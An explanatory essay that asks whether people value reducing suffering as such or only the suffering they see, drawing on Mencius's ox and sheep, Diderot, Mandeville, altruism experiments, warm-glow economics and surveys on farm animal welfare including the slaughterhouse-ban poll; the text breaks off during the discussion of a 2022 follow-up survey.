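# Do most people value reducing suffering, or only the suffering they can see?

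## What it means to value reducing suffering, and what counts as visible

Most people say that suffering is bad, and most people also buy things made in ways that cause suffering they never see. One explanation is that they want less suffering, but price, habit or ignorance gets in the way. Another is that they want to avoid seeing suffering, knowing about it or being blamed for it, so suffering out of view hardly troubles them. These explanations are hard to tell apart when suffering is in plain view, because both predict the same behaviour. For example, someone who finds an injured dog on the doorstep will probably call a vet in either case.

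### The ox and the sheep

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, discussed a case of this kind with King Xuan of Qi, one of the states China had by then split into. The conversation is in chapter 1A7 of the *Mencius*, the collection of his dialogues.

In *Liang Hui Wang I*, a king sitting in his hall saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could be used to consecrate a bell. The king told him to let it go, saying, "I cannot bear its frightened appearance" (Chinese Text Project translation). The man asked whether they should then skip the ceremony, and the king told him to use a sheep instead.

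His subjects concluded that he was being cheap, since a sheep costs less than an ox. Mencius told the king he knew that was not the reason, but asked what difference there was between an ox and a sheep if the king minded an innocent creature going to its death. The king laughed and admitted that he did not know what he had been thinking. Mencius answered, "You saw the ox, and had not seen the sheep." He said that a gentleman who has seen animals alive cannot bear to see them die, and once he has heard their dying cries he cannot bear to eat their flesh, so he keeps away from the slaughterhouse and the kitchen.

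Count the animals, and the king's order achieved nothing. One died in place of another. So what did he want?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* interprets the king's compassion as real but undeveloped. Mencius thought that everyone is born with "sprouts" of virtue, which show only fitfully until they are cultivated, and the king's feeling for the ox was one of these. But the king felt little for his subjects, who were suffering under his wars and taxes. Mencius wanted him to *extend* his compassion to them. The king would have to recognise that their suffering resembled the ox's in the way that matters, come to feel about them as he had felt about the ox, and change his policies to match. Mencius rejected the excuse that the king was unable to do this, comparing him to a man who can lift three thousand catties but claims he cannot lift a feather, when in fact he is not using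 his strength.

It is less clear how noticing a resemblance is supposed to produce a feeling, a question David Nivison revived among Western scholars in 1980. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius*, held that a single universal Pattern is fully present in each thing, including the knower, so knowing it already moves a person to act. Philip J. Ivanhoe, according to a reader's summary in the online discussion *Analogical Reasoning*, looks instead to a spontaneous reaction that other things easily drown out until a person learns to recognise and cultivate it. If the king already felt something for his people, however faintly, then he cared about suffering he did not see and needed reminding. If Mencius had to create the feeling, the king had only a capacity for concern.

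The less flattering reading is that the king wanted relief from the sight. The advice about the kitchen fits this reading well, since the gentleman who follows it goes on eating meat. Lee (2024), in *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7*, notes that the king and the gentleman both feel compassion for the animals they perceive, and that Mencius called the king's swap *renshu*, a "technique" of benevolence or perhaps just the "path" it takes. If "path" is right, Mencius was describing the course compassion tends to take, not necessarily recommending it. Sung (2020), in *Bu ren 不忍 (Cannot bear to harm) in the Mencius*, argues that anyone who "cannot bear" a harm in Mencius's sense must, among other conditions, take an unmediated perspective and identify the victim as a particular individual, and someone who only hears that some sheep is about to die does neither.

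Mencius's wording does not settle whether the king was troubled by what he saw or by what the ox felt. Where Mencius tells the king that he understood his motive, the translation on the Chinese Text Project has "not being able to bear the sight", and the one in ICAR's *ATC — Mencius, presence, ox* has "you could not bear its distress". The Chinese at that point has only *bu ren*, "cannot bear", without a noun for either "sight" or "distress".

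Keeping away from the kitchen is not proof of indifference, either. Defenders of the practice reply that compassion needs protecting, and that a man who taught himself to eat despite the animals' cries would weaken the feeling that makes him humane. That may be true, but his staying away does not help the animals.

### Distance and blame

In *Lettre sur les aveugles à l'usage de ceux qui voient* (*Letter on the Blind*, 1749), the French philosopher Denis Diderot suspected blind people of being unfeeling, because a cry is the only outward sign of pain that reaches them. He asked what difference a blind man can find between someone urinating and someone bleeding without complaint. He thought that distance, or the small size of the creature in pain, affects sighted people as blindness affects the blind. Without the fear of punishment, he thought, many people would find it easier to kill a man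 so far away that he looked no bigger than a swallow than to slaughter an ox with their own hands. He saw the same principle at work when people pity a horse in pain and when they crush an ant without a scruple.

The historian Carlo Ginzburg (1994), in *Killing a Chinese Mandarin*, finds an early form of this idea in Aristotle, who wrote that sufferings ten thousand years away excite little pity or none. Ginzburg also notes that Diderot didn't say which moral to draw from his principle. A reader who accepts it might extend his compassion for horses to ants, or might equally extend his indifference to ants to horses and people. The Marquis de Sade argued for something close to the latter. Mencius seems to have assumed that a king who saw his inconsistency would resolve it by becoming kinder.

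Diderot returned to distance in a dialogue of 1773, this time connecting it with blame. He suggested that a murderer's remorse may fade once he has moved from Paris to China and can no longer see the corpse, because remorse comes less from horror at oneself than from fear of what others would say and do. This appalled Chateaubriand, a Catholic writer, who replied with a thought experiment. He imagined that he could kill a man in China just by wishing it and inherit his fortune, certain that nobody would ever know. He reported that a voice within him protested at the very idea.

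Both men relied only on their own introspection. Chateaubriand's case is also about killing someone, and a person might recoil from that yet be comfortable leaving distant suffering alone. But his example separates whether the observer can see the victim's suffering from whether anyone else can see what the observer does, which usually coincide. Someone who behaves well only when others are watching is responding to being seen, whether or not he can see the victim.

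### Seen, known and expressed

Suffering here means experience that feels bad enough that whoever has it would want it to stop, such as pain, fear, nausea or grief. Humans have such experiences, and on the ordinary view so do oxen and sheep. People also mind things that need not involve suffering, such as a painless death or an injustice that the victim never discovers. King Xuan mixed concern about suffering with concern about injustice when he said that the ox looked frightened and that it looked like an innocent person going to execution. Calming the ox would have addressed only the first concern.

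Nothing in that definition mentions an onlooker. "Visible" does need one, at least in two of its three senses.

*Seen* suffering is suffering that the observer sees or hears, as when the king watched the ox tremble. *Known* suffering is suffering that the observer has been told about or has inferred. The king knew that a sheep would die because he had just ordered it. *Expressed* suffering is suffering that the sufferer shows outwardly, whether or not anyone is there to notice. A pig screaming in a closed shed is expressing its pain even if nobody hears it.

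A person can respond to one of these and not to the others. King Xuan responded to what he saw and did nothing about what he merely knew. Conversely, a man may send money every month to a famine he has only read about, yet step past the beggar outside his bank. Diderot's example of a man who bleeds without making a sound isolates expression. A sighted passer-by can see the wound and infer suffering from it, but the man himself gives no sign. The example raises the question of whether the passer-by would feel less than if the man groaned.

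About thirty-three years after the *Letter*, Diderot wrote an addition to it describing Mélanie de Salignac, a blind woman who never forgave him for writing that the blind must be cruel. In his account, she said that some unhappy people know how to suffer without complaining, and she believed that she would soon guess who they were and pity them all the more. This is one person's report about herself, told by a friend who admired her, but it is at least a coherent description of someone who pities people when she infers that they are suffering, even if they don't cry out.

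People can also show signs of suffering without suffering. In the passage that Ginzburg quotes, Aristotle remarked that people who use gestures, voice and dress to dramatic effect arouse more pity, because they bring the evil before our eyes. An audience that weeps at a tragedy is responding to an actor who isn't suffering. So a strong reaction to signs of suffering is not by itself evidence that someone wants there to be less suffering.

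### Wanting something for its own sake

A desire for something is *instrumental* when a person wants it because she expects it to lead to something else she wants, and *ultimate* when she wants it for its own sake. Wanting the bus to come is nearly always instrumental. The king's wish that the man release the ox was presumably instrumental too, and the dispute is over what he ultimately wanted. He may have wanted the ox to stop being afraid, or he may have wanted to stop feeling bad himself. His subjects thought he wanted to save the price of an ox.

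*Concern for suffering as such* is an ultimate desire that there be less suffering, whether or not one ever sees or hears of it. *Aversion to witnessing* is a desire to end one's own distress at another's suffering, and looking away can satisfy it as well as helping can. (Three further explanations compete with these, and the next section takes them all together.)

The same action can serve a desire to reduce suffering or a desire to stop feeling distressed, so we can tell them apart only by varying the means. Suppose a courtier had offered to kill the ox at the back gate, out of the king's sight. A king who wanted only to stop feeling distressed would have had little reason to refuse. King Xuan did not ask for this, although it was simpler than finding a sheep, and that counts slightly in his favour. It is weak evidence, because nobody made him the offer and the thought of the ox might have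 gone on bothering him anyway. People can be distressed by what they know as well as what they see, so moving the suffering out of sight removes only part of the distress.

The king's motive may have fallen between the two desires. He may have wanted the ox to live for its own sake, but wanted nothing on behalf of sheep. That would not be selfish, but it would not be concern for suffering as such either, because it arose only when he met the victim. If most people's concern is like this, then it is false both that they care only about themselves and that they want there to be less suffering.

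People may have several of these desires at once, in different strengths. The useful question is then how much a person would give up to satisfy each one.

### Three accounts of what a person values

Wanting something and valuing it may not be the same, and philosophers and economists disagree about what valuing is. The same person can count as valuing the reduction of suffering under one definition but not under another.

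Suppose a shopper buys eggs every week. Eggs from caged hens cost three dollars a dozen and cage-free eggs cost five. She knows roughly what a cage is like, and she buys the cheaper eggs.

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose, and call the result their revealed preferences. If a shopper buys caged eggs when cage-free ones cost two dollars more a dozen, then by this standard the extra room for the hens is worth less than two dollars to her, and possibly nothing. This method has the advantage of not relying on what people say they value, but a choice only reflects how the chooser understood the options. If she thinks the cage-free label is fraudulent, or that the shop will order just as many caged eggs whatever she does, then her purchase is evidence of those beliefs and little evidence of how much she cares about hens.

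In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants, however strongly. His example is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket but doesn't think there is anything to be said for doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, put forward as making up a good and defensible life. Suppose our shopper has no objection to keeping or killing hens, but judges calmly at home that they ought to have room to move about and that two dollars is a fair price for it. On Watson's account, she values cage-free eggs and acts against her values in the shop.

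Watson's distinction does not automatically favour compassion, though. A nurse who flinches from giving a child an injection wants to stop but does not value stopping. Pity at a painful sight can likewise be an urge that a person would disown on reflection. Reflection also has to be honest to count, and that is hard to check, even in oneself. King Xuan, for example, looked into his own mind and found nothing until Mencius told him what to look for.

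In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Valuing something means wanting to want it, and the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis's theory is about what is valuable for some "we", but the same test can be applied to a single shopper. If she vividly imagined the whole life of a laying hen, caged or not, including the slaughter at the end and the killing of male chicks at the hatchery, and just as vividly imagined what eggs add to her breakfasts, she might want to want no part in egg production. She might also find that life in a barn is better than she had feared, so the test does not guarantee a compassionate result. The three accounts could therefore favor her buying caged eggs, cage-free eggs and no eggs, respectively.

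Lewis's condition is awkward to apply here because vivid imagining makes hidden suffering very like seen suffering. While she was imagining the hens' pain, a shopper who cared only about her own distress would also want it to stop. We should therefore ask what she would want, while fully acquainted with their pain, for the years after she has forgotten it. If she would choose a pill that erased the memory and cost less than the better eggs, and be content with that, she never had the concern for hens that her reaction suggested.

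Each kind of evidence bears more on some of the three accounts than on others. Purchases are mostly evidence about choice, and considered answers are mostly evidence about reflection. Showing people what they had not pictured comes closest to meeting Lewis's condition, though not very close. So a finding that shoppers will not pay two dollars is a real result about one sense of valuing, but it does not settle the other two.

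### "Most people", and what they would pay

"Most people" means more than half of a named population, such as the adults of one country in a given year or the students in one experiment. An average cannot establish what most people value. Suppose that ten people in a hundred would each pay 100 dollars to improve the lives of hens, and the other ninety would pay nothing. The average is ten dollars, which could be mistaken for moderate, widespread concern. Similarly, if people who watch a film about farming give more on average than people who do not, a responsive minority may account for the entire difference.

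The claim also needs a threshold. Almost everyone would relieve suffering if they had to give up nothing, so saying that most people would spare the ox on those terms is a much weaker claim than saying that most would give up an ox to spare it. A common way to state the threshold is *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to get a stated change. Our shopper's refusal shows that hers is at most two dollars a dozen, but not that it is zero, since she might have paid a dollar fifty. The figures are also not quite comparable between people, because two dollars is a larger sacrifice for someone with little money.

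Less suffering is also a *public good*, because everyone who cares about it benefits no matter who pays, so each person is tempted to leave the paying to others. Suppose a thousand people would each pay up to five dollars for a farm to get rid of its cages, and the conversion costs 2,000 dollars. If each paid two dollars, they would all come out ahead. But no one will pay 2,000 dollars for something worth five dollars to them, and each person does best if the others pay and they don't. Without some arrangement that binds them all, such as a law, the cages may well stay.

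But someone who only wants to avoid seeing cages can do so at once by not visiting the farm, without help from the other 999. A person who would gladly pay her share of a general improvement, but sees no point in paying alone, may buy the same eggs as someone who just prefers not to think about hens.

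## Five explanations of concern about suffering, and what each predicts

There are five possible explanations for why the shopper buys caged eggs. She might think paying extra is futile if other shoppers don't, or she might not want to think about hens. She might care mainly about feeling or looking good, and eggs are a poor way to do either. She might object to cruelty or neglected duty, and mind suffering only when it involves one of them. Or she may have had no view about hens until somebody asked her.

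People often don't know their ultimate goals or won't admit to them, so asking someone why she helps is not a reliable way to find out. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article on why people help, recommends changing the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach one of the possible goals. For example, if a student stays interested after the grades are in, a better grade was not her only goal.

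### Concern for suffering as such, held back

The social psychologist Daniel Batson made the best-known experimental case that people can want another person's suffering to end for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, he distinguishes *empathic concern*, tenderness or sympathy towards someone in need, from *personal distress*, alarm or upset on one's own account. He holds that empathic concern produces an ultimate desire for the other person's good. In his experiments, people who felt a lot of empathic concern kept helping even when they could easily leave.

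Batson's hypothesis is about what people want for someone they feel empathy for. It makes no prediction about whether they want anything for the millions of people they have never heard of.

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that reducing extreme suffering matters more than anything else. He suspects that most people would agree, or at least strongly sympathise, if they came face to face with real cases of it. He imagines us walking past a house where someone is in torment that we could relieve at no risk to ourselves. Hardly anything else would seem as important, and it is unclear why the distance to the house should change that. If he is right, people already care about extreme suffering but seldom notice how many cases their concern applies to.

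Vinding also thinks that we judge ourselves too leniently when we merely let suffering happen. Few people would defend taking a hundred dollars in return for a stranger being tortured for an hour. Refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture feels quite different, although the outcome is practically the same. He attributes this largely to our expecting others to judge us more harshly for what we do than for what we allow. He may well be right, in which case some of what looks like concern for the victim is fear of blame.

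Another explanation for inaction is the futility of acting alone. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (James Andreoni, 1988) models donors who care only about the total amount of a public good, whoever pays for it. As the economy grows, the fraction of them who contribute shrinks to zero, so someone who gives nothing may still care. Andreoni concluded instead that the model must leave out something people get from giving, because many do give to large causes such as the American Red Cross.

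This explanation can be used to excuse any amount of inaction. If a person did nothing, we can always say she was distracted, was short of money or felt powerless. To be useful, the explanation has to predict that she will act when she is paying attention to the suffering, the cost is low and her own help makes the difference.

### Relief from witnessing

The eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville thought that a man who saves a baby about to drop into a fire deserves no credit, because he acts to spare himself the pain of watching it fall without trying to stop it. Psychologists now call this *aversive-arousal reduction*, and In-Mind treats Mandeville's example as a case of it.

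Mandeville thought pity was common and could be strong. He believed even a murderer would feel it if he had to watch an animal kill a small child. But he thought seeing or hearing suffering was what aroused it. In his view, when we are told that three or four thousand strangers have been killed with swords, we say we pity them, and perhaps believe it, but we feel very little. He also thought thousands of people give money to beggars for the same reason they pay to have their corns cut, which is to walk comfortably.

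This explanation fits people who can't bear to see an animal hurt but never ask how animals are treated out of sight. The man may find a falling baby more distressing than a falling log because he already cares about the baby. But finding suffering painful is different from wanting it to stop for the sufferer's sake, since a passenger can find an infant's crying unbearable and wish only for earplugs.

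Suffering that people know about but don't see can also distress them, which makes this explanation harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if your mother were in grave distress, you would hardly expect to feel fine just because you had left the room. So someone who helps a sufferer she will never see may still be doing it to relieve her own distress.

### Feeling good and looking good

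In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni proposed that donors also get a *warm glow*, or satisfaction from their own giving. Economists write a pure altruist's utility as *U*(*x*, *G*), where *x* is what she spends on herself and *G* is the total that everyone gives to the cause. Andreoni's "impure" altruist has *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where *g* is her own gift. Her gift raises her utility both by adding to the total and because she gave it herself.

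The warm-glow term explains why people still give in a large economy, because a donor's glow does not shrink when millions of others give as well. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) argue in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that someone who gives ten dollars to famine relief gets her satisfaction from giving it, not from the minuscule increase in the cause's funds. They also observe that donors are content to know that something will be done, whereas shoppers usually insist on fairly detailed information about what they buy.

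Wanting to look good is a separate motive from warm glow, although economists often group them together. Andreoni himself listed social pressure and guilt alongside warm glow. A secret gift can give the donor a warm glow but can't improve their reputation. Secrecy is hard to arrange, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people whose decisions are hidden from others may still believe that an all-knowing God sees them, and many believe that God rewards helping and punishes neglect.

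The glow seems to presuppose some concern, since nobody gets it from throwing money away. The donor has to believe that she is doing some good. But she may not care how much good she does, and she may be disappointed to learn that someone else has already done it.

### Cruelty, duty, relationships and nature

Some unselfish people aren't concerned with suffering itself. A man may be furious at a boy who torments a cat but unmoved when an owl tears up a mouse. A woman may nurse her father because he is her father, and a conservationist may want wolves back in the valley although the deer will suffer for it. Their views about suffering depend on who causes it, who undergoes it or what it is part of.

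Batson calls one such motive *principlism*, an ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle such as fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues more broadly that any norm people learn from their culture might produce an ultimate desire to comply with it. To show that an act of helping was altruistic, researchers would have to rule out all of these desires, and according to the entry, they have not begun to do so.

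There is a little evidence that blame matters. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, respondents offered to pay more to prevent or remedy a threat to health or the environment when people had caused it than when nature had, though the difference was not large. The threats included environmental damage as well as harm to people, so this is only weak evidence about concern for suffering.

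Duty can also make people avoid information. Nyborg (2008), in *I Don't Want to Hear About it*, argues that people who want to meet their moral obligations may dislike learning that contributions are valuable. A dutiful man might cross the road to avoid a charity collector for this reason, and he would look the same as someone who can't stand hearing about misery.

Someone who wants to do her duty will behave almost exactly like someone who cares about suffering as such if that duty is to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. Their behavior will differ only when she can fulfill the duty without reducing suffering, for instance by giving her tithe to a charity she knows is useless.

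### No settled preference

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic thinks that people work out many of their preferences when somebody asks, and that the way of asking affects what they come up with. He likens these preferences to the pitches of a baseball umpire in an old story, who insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

His evidence comes largely from gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people one bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists who tried to discredit the result reproduced it instead. Later experimenters eliminated such reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but hardly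 anyone gets that sort of practice at putting a value on strangers' suffering.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, found something similar with public causes. They asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum to rate the moral satisfaction of helping. Damage to coral reefs scored 3.54 when it came first, and multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly scored 2.84. But when each came second, so that people had the other to compare it with, the cancer scored 4.18 and the reefs 3.24. Did those visitors care more about reefs or about old people with cancer? It depended on the order of the questions. (The order did not reverse the dollar amounts in a companion study, where the cancer attracted more money either way.)

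On this view, a dollar answer expresses an attitude, meaning how strongly someone likes or dislikes a thing, on a scale that just happens to be in dollars. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, described such contributions as a purchase of moral satisfaction, and found that people tended to offer the most to causes they expected to enjoy supporting. "Purchase of moral satisfaction" fits the warm-glow explanation equally well. The two explanations differ on whether donors had a stable willingness to pay a particular amount for that satisfaction before they were asked.

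The extreme version, that people have no preference until someone asks, looks too strong. Kahneman and Ritov had different groups judge public issues by importance, political support, expected satisfaction and dollars, and the average rankings were very similar. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier baseline within a week, and in one experiment within fifteen minutes. A more believable version is that most people dislike suffering but have no fixed idea of what they would give up to reduce it.

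### Six changes and what they should do

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is a person's only motive, helping is equally demanding in every case, and she believes what she hears about the situation. In the table, "helping" means how much she would give up to help.

| What changes | Suffering as such | Relief from witnessing | Feeling or looking good | Cruelty, duty, relationships or nature | No settled preference |
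|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sufferer is hidden | No change, if she keeps the suffering in mind | Falls, to nothing if she also stops thinking about it | No change, if she still gets the credit | No change for cruelty, duty or nature; falls if the bond came from meeting the victim | Depends on how vivid the description is |
| The helper will forget | No change | Falls | Falls for feeling good; no change for looking good | No change | No definite prediction |
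| Nobody will know | No change | No change | Falls for looking good; no change for feeling good | No change, unless the norm concerns appearances | No definite prediction |
| Someone else helps instead | Falls, to nothing if the help is complete | Falls, to nothing if the help is complete | Little change for feeling good, if she can still give | Falls, unless she thinks the duty is hers personally | Depends on how the question presents the other helper |
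| The number of victims doubles | Rises, up to double | Little change, unless she sees or imagines more | Little change, though this is disputed | Depends on the principle or bond | Little change, unless she sees both numbers |
| No one is to blame | No change | No change | Falls if helping then earns less praise | Falls for cruelty; no change for a duty to help | Falls if outrage was pushing the answer up |

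If people help less when the sufferer is hidden, that doesn't settle whether they care only about suffering they can see. People who care about suffering as such but forget about whatever is out of view would also help less. A fair test would hide the sufferer and then remind the helper, just before she chooses, that the suffering is still going on.

Adding a second helper identifies warm glow, but it doesn't separate concern for suffering as such from relief from witnessing it either, since both are satisfied once the pain stops. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) explains the logic. A pure altruist decides how much she wants the cause to have in total, based on the sum of her own income and what others give. Suppose the government taxes her one dollar and gives it to the cause. Her income falls by a dollar and giving by others rises by a dollar, so the sum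 and her preferred total stay the same, and she cuts her own gift by exactly one dollar. A donor who also enjoys giving cuts her gift by less, because the government's dollar gives her no warm glow.

Researchers disagree about whether warm glow predicts that donations will stay about the same when the number of victims doubles. Kahneman and Ritov expect people who donate for the satisfaction of it to pay about as much for a small cause as for a large one. Bishop (2018) doubts that Andreoni's version of warm glow would have this effect except under extreme conditions, and Baron (1996) reports experiments on insensitivity to quantity that mostly don't fit a warm-glow account. If donations barely change with the number of victims, that is evidence against the view that people care only about suffering as such, but it doesn't show that they give for the warm glow.

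### Paying to hide and paying to end

Suppose a woman can see and hear a neighbour's dog in pain from her kitchen window. Suppose also that she would pay up to 10 dollars for a vet to end the dog's pain, or up to 7 dollars for a screen that blocked the sight and sound of the dog but left it suffering. She would pay up to 3 dollars for a vet to end the same pain in a dog across town that she will never see.

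We can infer almost nothing about her motives from the 10 dollars, because all five explanations allow it. The 7 dollars is more informative, because a screen does nothing for the dog, so concern for suffering as such cannot explain any of that amount. If anything, the figure understates how much she wants to avoid the sight, since she may be a little ashamed of buying a screen instead of calling a vet. The 3 dollars can't be for relief from the sight, because she doesn't see the dog. It might come from concern for suffering as such, unease at having heard about the dog, a warm glow, a sense of duty or anger at the owner. She may also have made up the number because she was asked for one.

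If she cared only about what she saw, she would have paid 10 dollars for the vet, 10 for the screen and nothing for the dog across town. If she cared only about suffering as such, she would have paid 10 dollars for the vet, nothing for the screen and 10 for the dog across town. Neither explanation alone accounts for what she paid, though each could explain part of it.

At equal prices she would choose the vet over the screen, because the vet is worth 3 dollars more to her. So her willingness to pay 7 dollars for the screen doesn't show that she would rather hide the pain than end it. She would choose the screen only if it were more than 3 dollars cheaper. Outside the example, hiding pain usually is cheaper than ending it, and it is often free, because she can draw the curtain. If the curtain works as well as the screen, she would call the vet only if the visit cost less than 3 dollars, even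 though she would have paid 10 if she'd had to watch.

Her figure for the dog across town could have been 1 dollar or 5 without any inconsistency, so the fact that 7 and 3 make 10 doesn't show that she is seven-tenths squeamish and three-tenths kind. Kahneman and colleagues describe the rule that does apply, the economist Peter Diamond's *add-up test*. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what someone would pay for two things together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first. So her figures must sum to 10 only if we ask about her neighbour's dog with the screen already up. She has no memory of the dog across town whimpering, which might lower her figure for it. But she also hasn't just tried to hide that dog, and she might feel better about a gift made with a clear conscience.

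Even if she is asked the right question, her answers may not add up. Kahneman and colleagues would be very surprised if stated amounts reliably passed this test. A failure would be better evidence of how she produces numbers than of what she feels for dogs.

Further questions could show what the 3 dollars are for. If she offers only 2 when we promise that she will forget the dog whatever she decides, the other dollar was for peace of mind, or perhaps for pride in a decision she would no longer remember. If she would still give 50 cents to be the one who pays the vet when a stranger would otherwise certainly pay, that 50 cents looks like warm glow. Some of the remaining 1.50 might be anger at the owner, so we ask about a dog hurt by a falling branch. If the answer is still 1.50, the main candidates left are concern for suffering as such and a duty to help. But if we ask again next week and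 she says 6 dollars, her answers vary too much to be divided up this way.

### Why motives are usually mixed

One visit to the vet would stop the dog's pain and the woman's distress, and might make the neighbours think better of her. She doesn't have to decide which of these she is paying for. If the relief is worth 7 dollars to her and everything else is worth 3, she will pay a vet who charges 8, although neither would have been enough alone, so no single motive explains why she helped.

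This also limits what a test can show. In-Mind's rule is to change the situation and rule out a goal if people still help. But that result shows only that the goal was not their only one. Someone who still helps a little once the suffering is out of sight may have been helping mostly for relief from seeing it.

The alternative is to estimate how much each motive contributes. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for a donor's utility:

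*U* = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, α is the weight on the total that the cause receives, and β is the weight on the donor's own gift. A model of this kind, fitted to donations in an experiment, classed 9% of participants as moved only by warm glow and split the rest about equally between pure altruists and people with both motives. These figures are shares of people, while α and β describe the mix of motives within one person, and a population could have any combination of the two.

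A person's mix of motives also changes with her circumstances, even if her values stay the same. In the formula, the last dollar she gives is worth α/*G* to her as an altruist and β/*g* as someone who enjoys giving. The paper's illustration sets α at 0.40 and β at 0.10. If she gives 10 dollars and nobody else gives, those terms are 0.04 and 0.01, so altruism accounts for four-fifths of her reason for giving the last dollar. If others have already given 90 dollars and she still gives 10, the terms are 0.004 and 0.01, and altruism accounts for less than a third.

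Wording may matter too. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, which tested whether people treat such payments as contributions, found that a model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the question described the payment as a tax. It suggests that people may have both selfish and unselfish motives, and that the framing of the question may change the balance between them. An estimate of how much people value reducing suffering therefore needs to be reported with the price, what others were already giving and the wording of the question.

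## Asking people in surveys

Surveys can cover people who never go near a farm and suffering that no respondent will ever see. Their weakness is that people can say animals deserve better without giving anything up. Someone who wants less suffering will say so, but so will someone who wants to seem kind or who had no view until the question came up. The usefulness of the answers therefore depends a lot on what people have to choose between.

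### What people say about farm animals

Large majorities say that farm animals should have better lives. In the European Commission's March 2023 Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people across the EU, 84% said that farm animals in their country should be better protected, and 60% said they would pay more for products from farms that treat animals well. In December 2025 YouGov polled 2,166 people in the UK for the animal charity FOUR PAWS, and 80% supported a ban on keeping farmed animals in cages. In a 2025 New Zealand poll reported in SAFE's *Public Opinion Snapshot* (2026), 88% agreed that animals should be able to go outside when they want.

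American answers are similar. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, between 82% and 85% of 1,049 respondents opposed battery cages, narrow crates for pregnant sows, cramped barns and the killing of male chicks. The researchers called the survey "Opinions on Farming Practices" to avoid biasing the answers, according to Sentient Media. Animal organisations ran or commissioned all of these polls except the Eurobarometer, whose figures are about as high.

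Some of the questions are only loosely about suffering. A New Zealander might want pigs to go outside because that seems natural, whether or not they suffer indoors. In the Animal Welfare Institute's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes About the Claim "Humanely Raised"* (2025), 83% of consumers said producers should not use that label unless they exceed the industry's minimum standards, but someone who just dislikes being misled would also agree.

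Support is lower for measures that threaten something people rely on. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that 56% of British respondents and 45% of Americans backed a ban on factory farming. Support is lower again when people describe their own shopping. In the YouGov poll, 65% called animal welfare important in choosing food, but only about a third said they considered it when buying meat or dairy products. According to *Animal welfare seen as important by 84% of shoppers* (2024), from the British farming body AHDB, 40% of consumers in one poll agreed that price was the most important factor when buying pork.

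In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, May and Kumar (2022) argue that weak will only partly explains why people who feel uneasy about farming still buy meat, and that many of them are not convinced they ought to eat less of it. If so, those people are not acting against their values, in Watson's sense, when they buy cheap pork.

### The poll on banning slaughterhouses

One American result looked far more radical than any of these. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to animals, surveyed 1,094 adults chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity and income. Respondents rated their agreement with statements including "I support a ban on slaughterhouses." Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, reported that 47.4% of those with an opinion agreed. The institute had registered a prediction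 beforehand, with 80% confidence, that the figure would fall between 15% and 42%.

Support was 43% among all respondents, including those with no opinion. That is still very high, given that Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports that only about 1% of Americans both call themselves vegetarian and say they eat no meat.

In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it, so no more than about 6% of the ban's supporters can have disagreed. It is hard to believe that most of these supporters had a meatless country in mind, although the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Americans could import meat after a ban, and a person may resent lectures from her neighbours without resenting laws. Only 58.0% of respondents thought that most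 farmed animals were treated well, but 75.4% thought that the animals their own food came from usually were, which may help explain how the ban's supporters could be uneasy about farming and still eat animals.

Researchers at Oklahoma State University thought the slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous", so they put the statement into their own monthly food survey, and 47% of their respondents agreed with it too. Faunalytics' *Consumer Attitudes On Food And Slaughterhouses* reports that the survey usually has at least 1,000 participants. The researchers then asked everyone who had agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat, and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat. About 73% said yes, according to Illinois Extension (2018). When the researchers counted the other 27% as opponents, support fell to about 34%, which they still considered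 too high.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, doubts that the follow-up question identified everyone who had misunderstood. To answer no, respondents had to admit to a researcher that they had just supported closing slaughterhouses without knowing what a slaughterhouse was. The question also combined two facts, and someone could know what happens in a slaughterhouse without having considered what they would eat if all slaughterhouses closed.

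Rethink Priorities therefore ran its own test in 2022 with fuller wording. The survey defined a slaughterhouse and told respondents that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal. Respondents then read that supporters say killing animals is wrong and no way of killing them for meat is humane. They also read that opponents say people have a right to eat meat, current practices are humane and affordable, and the law can prevent inhumane killing without a ban. Respondents could answer "support", "oppose" or "don't know".

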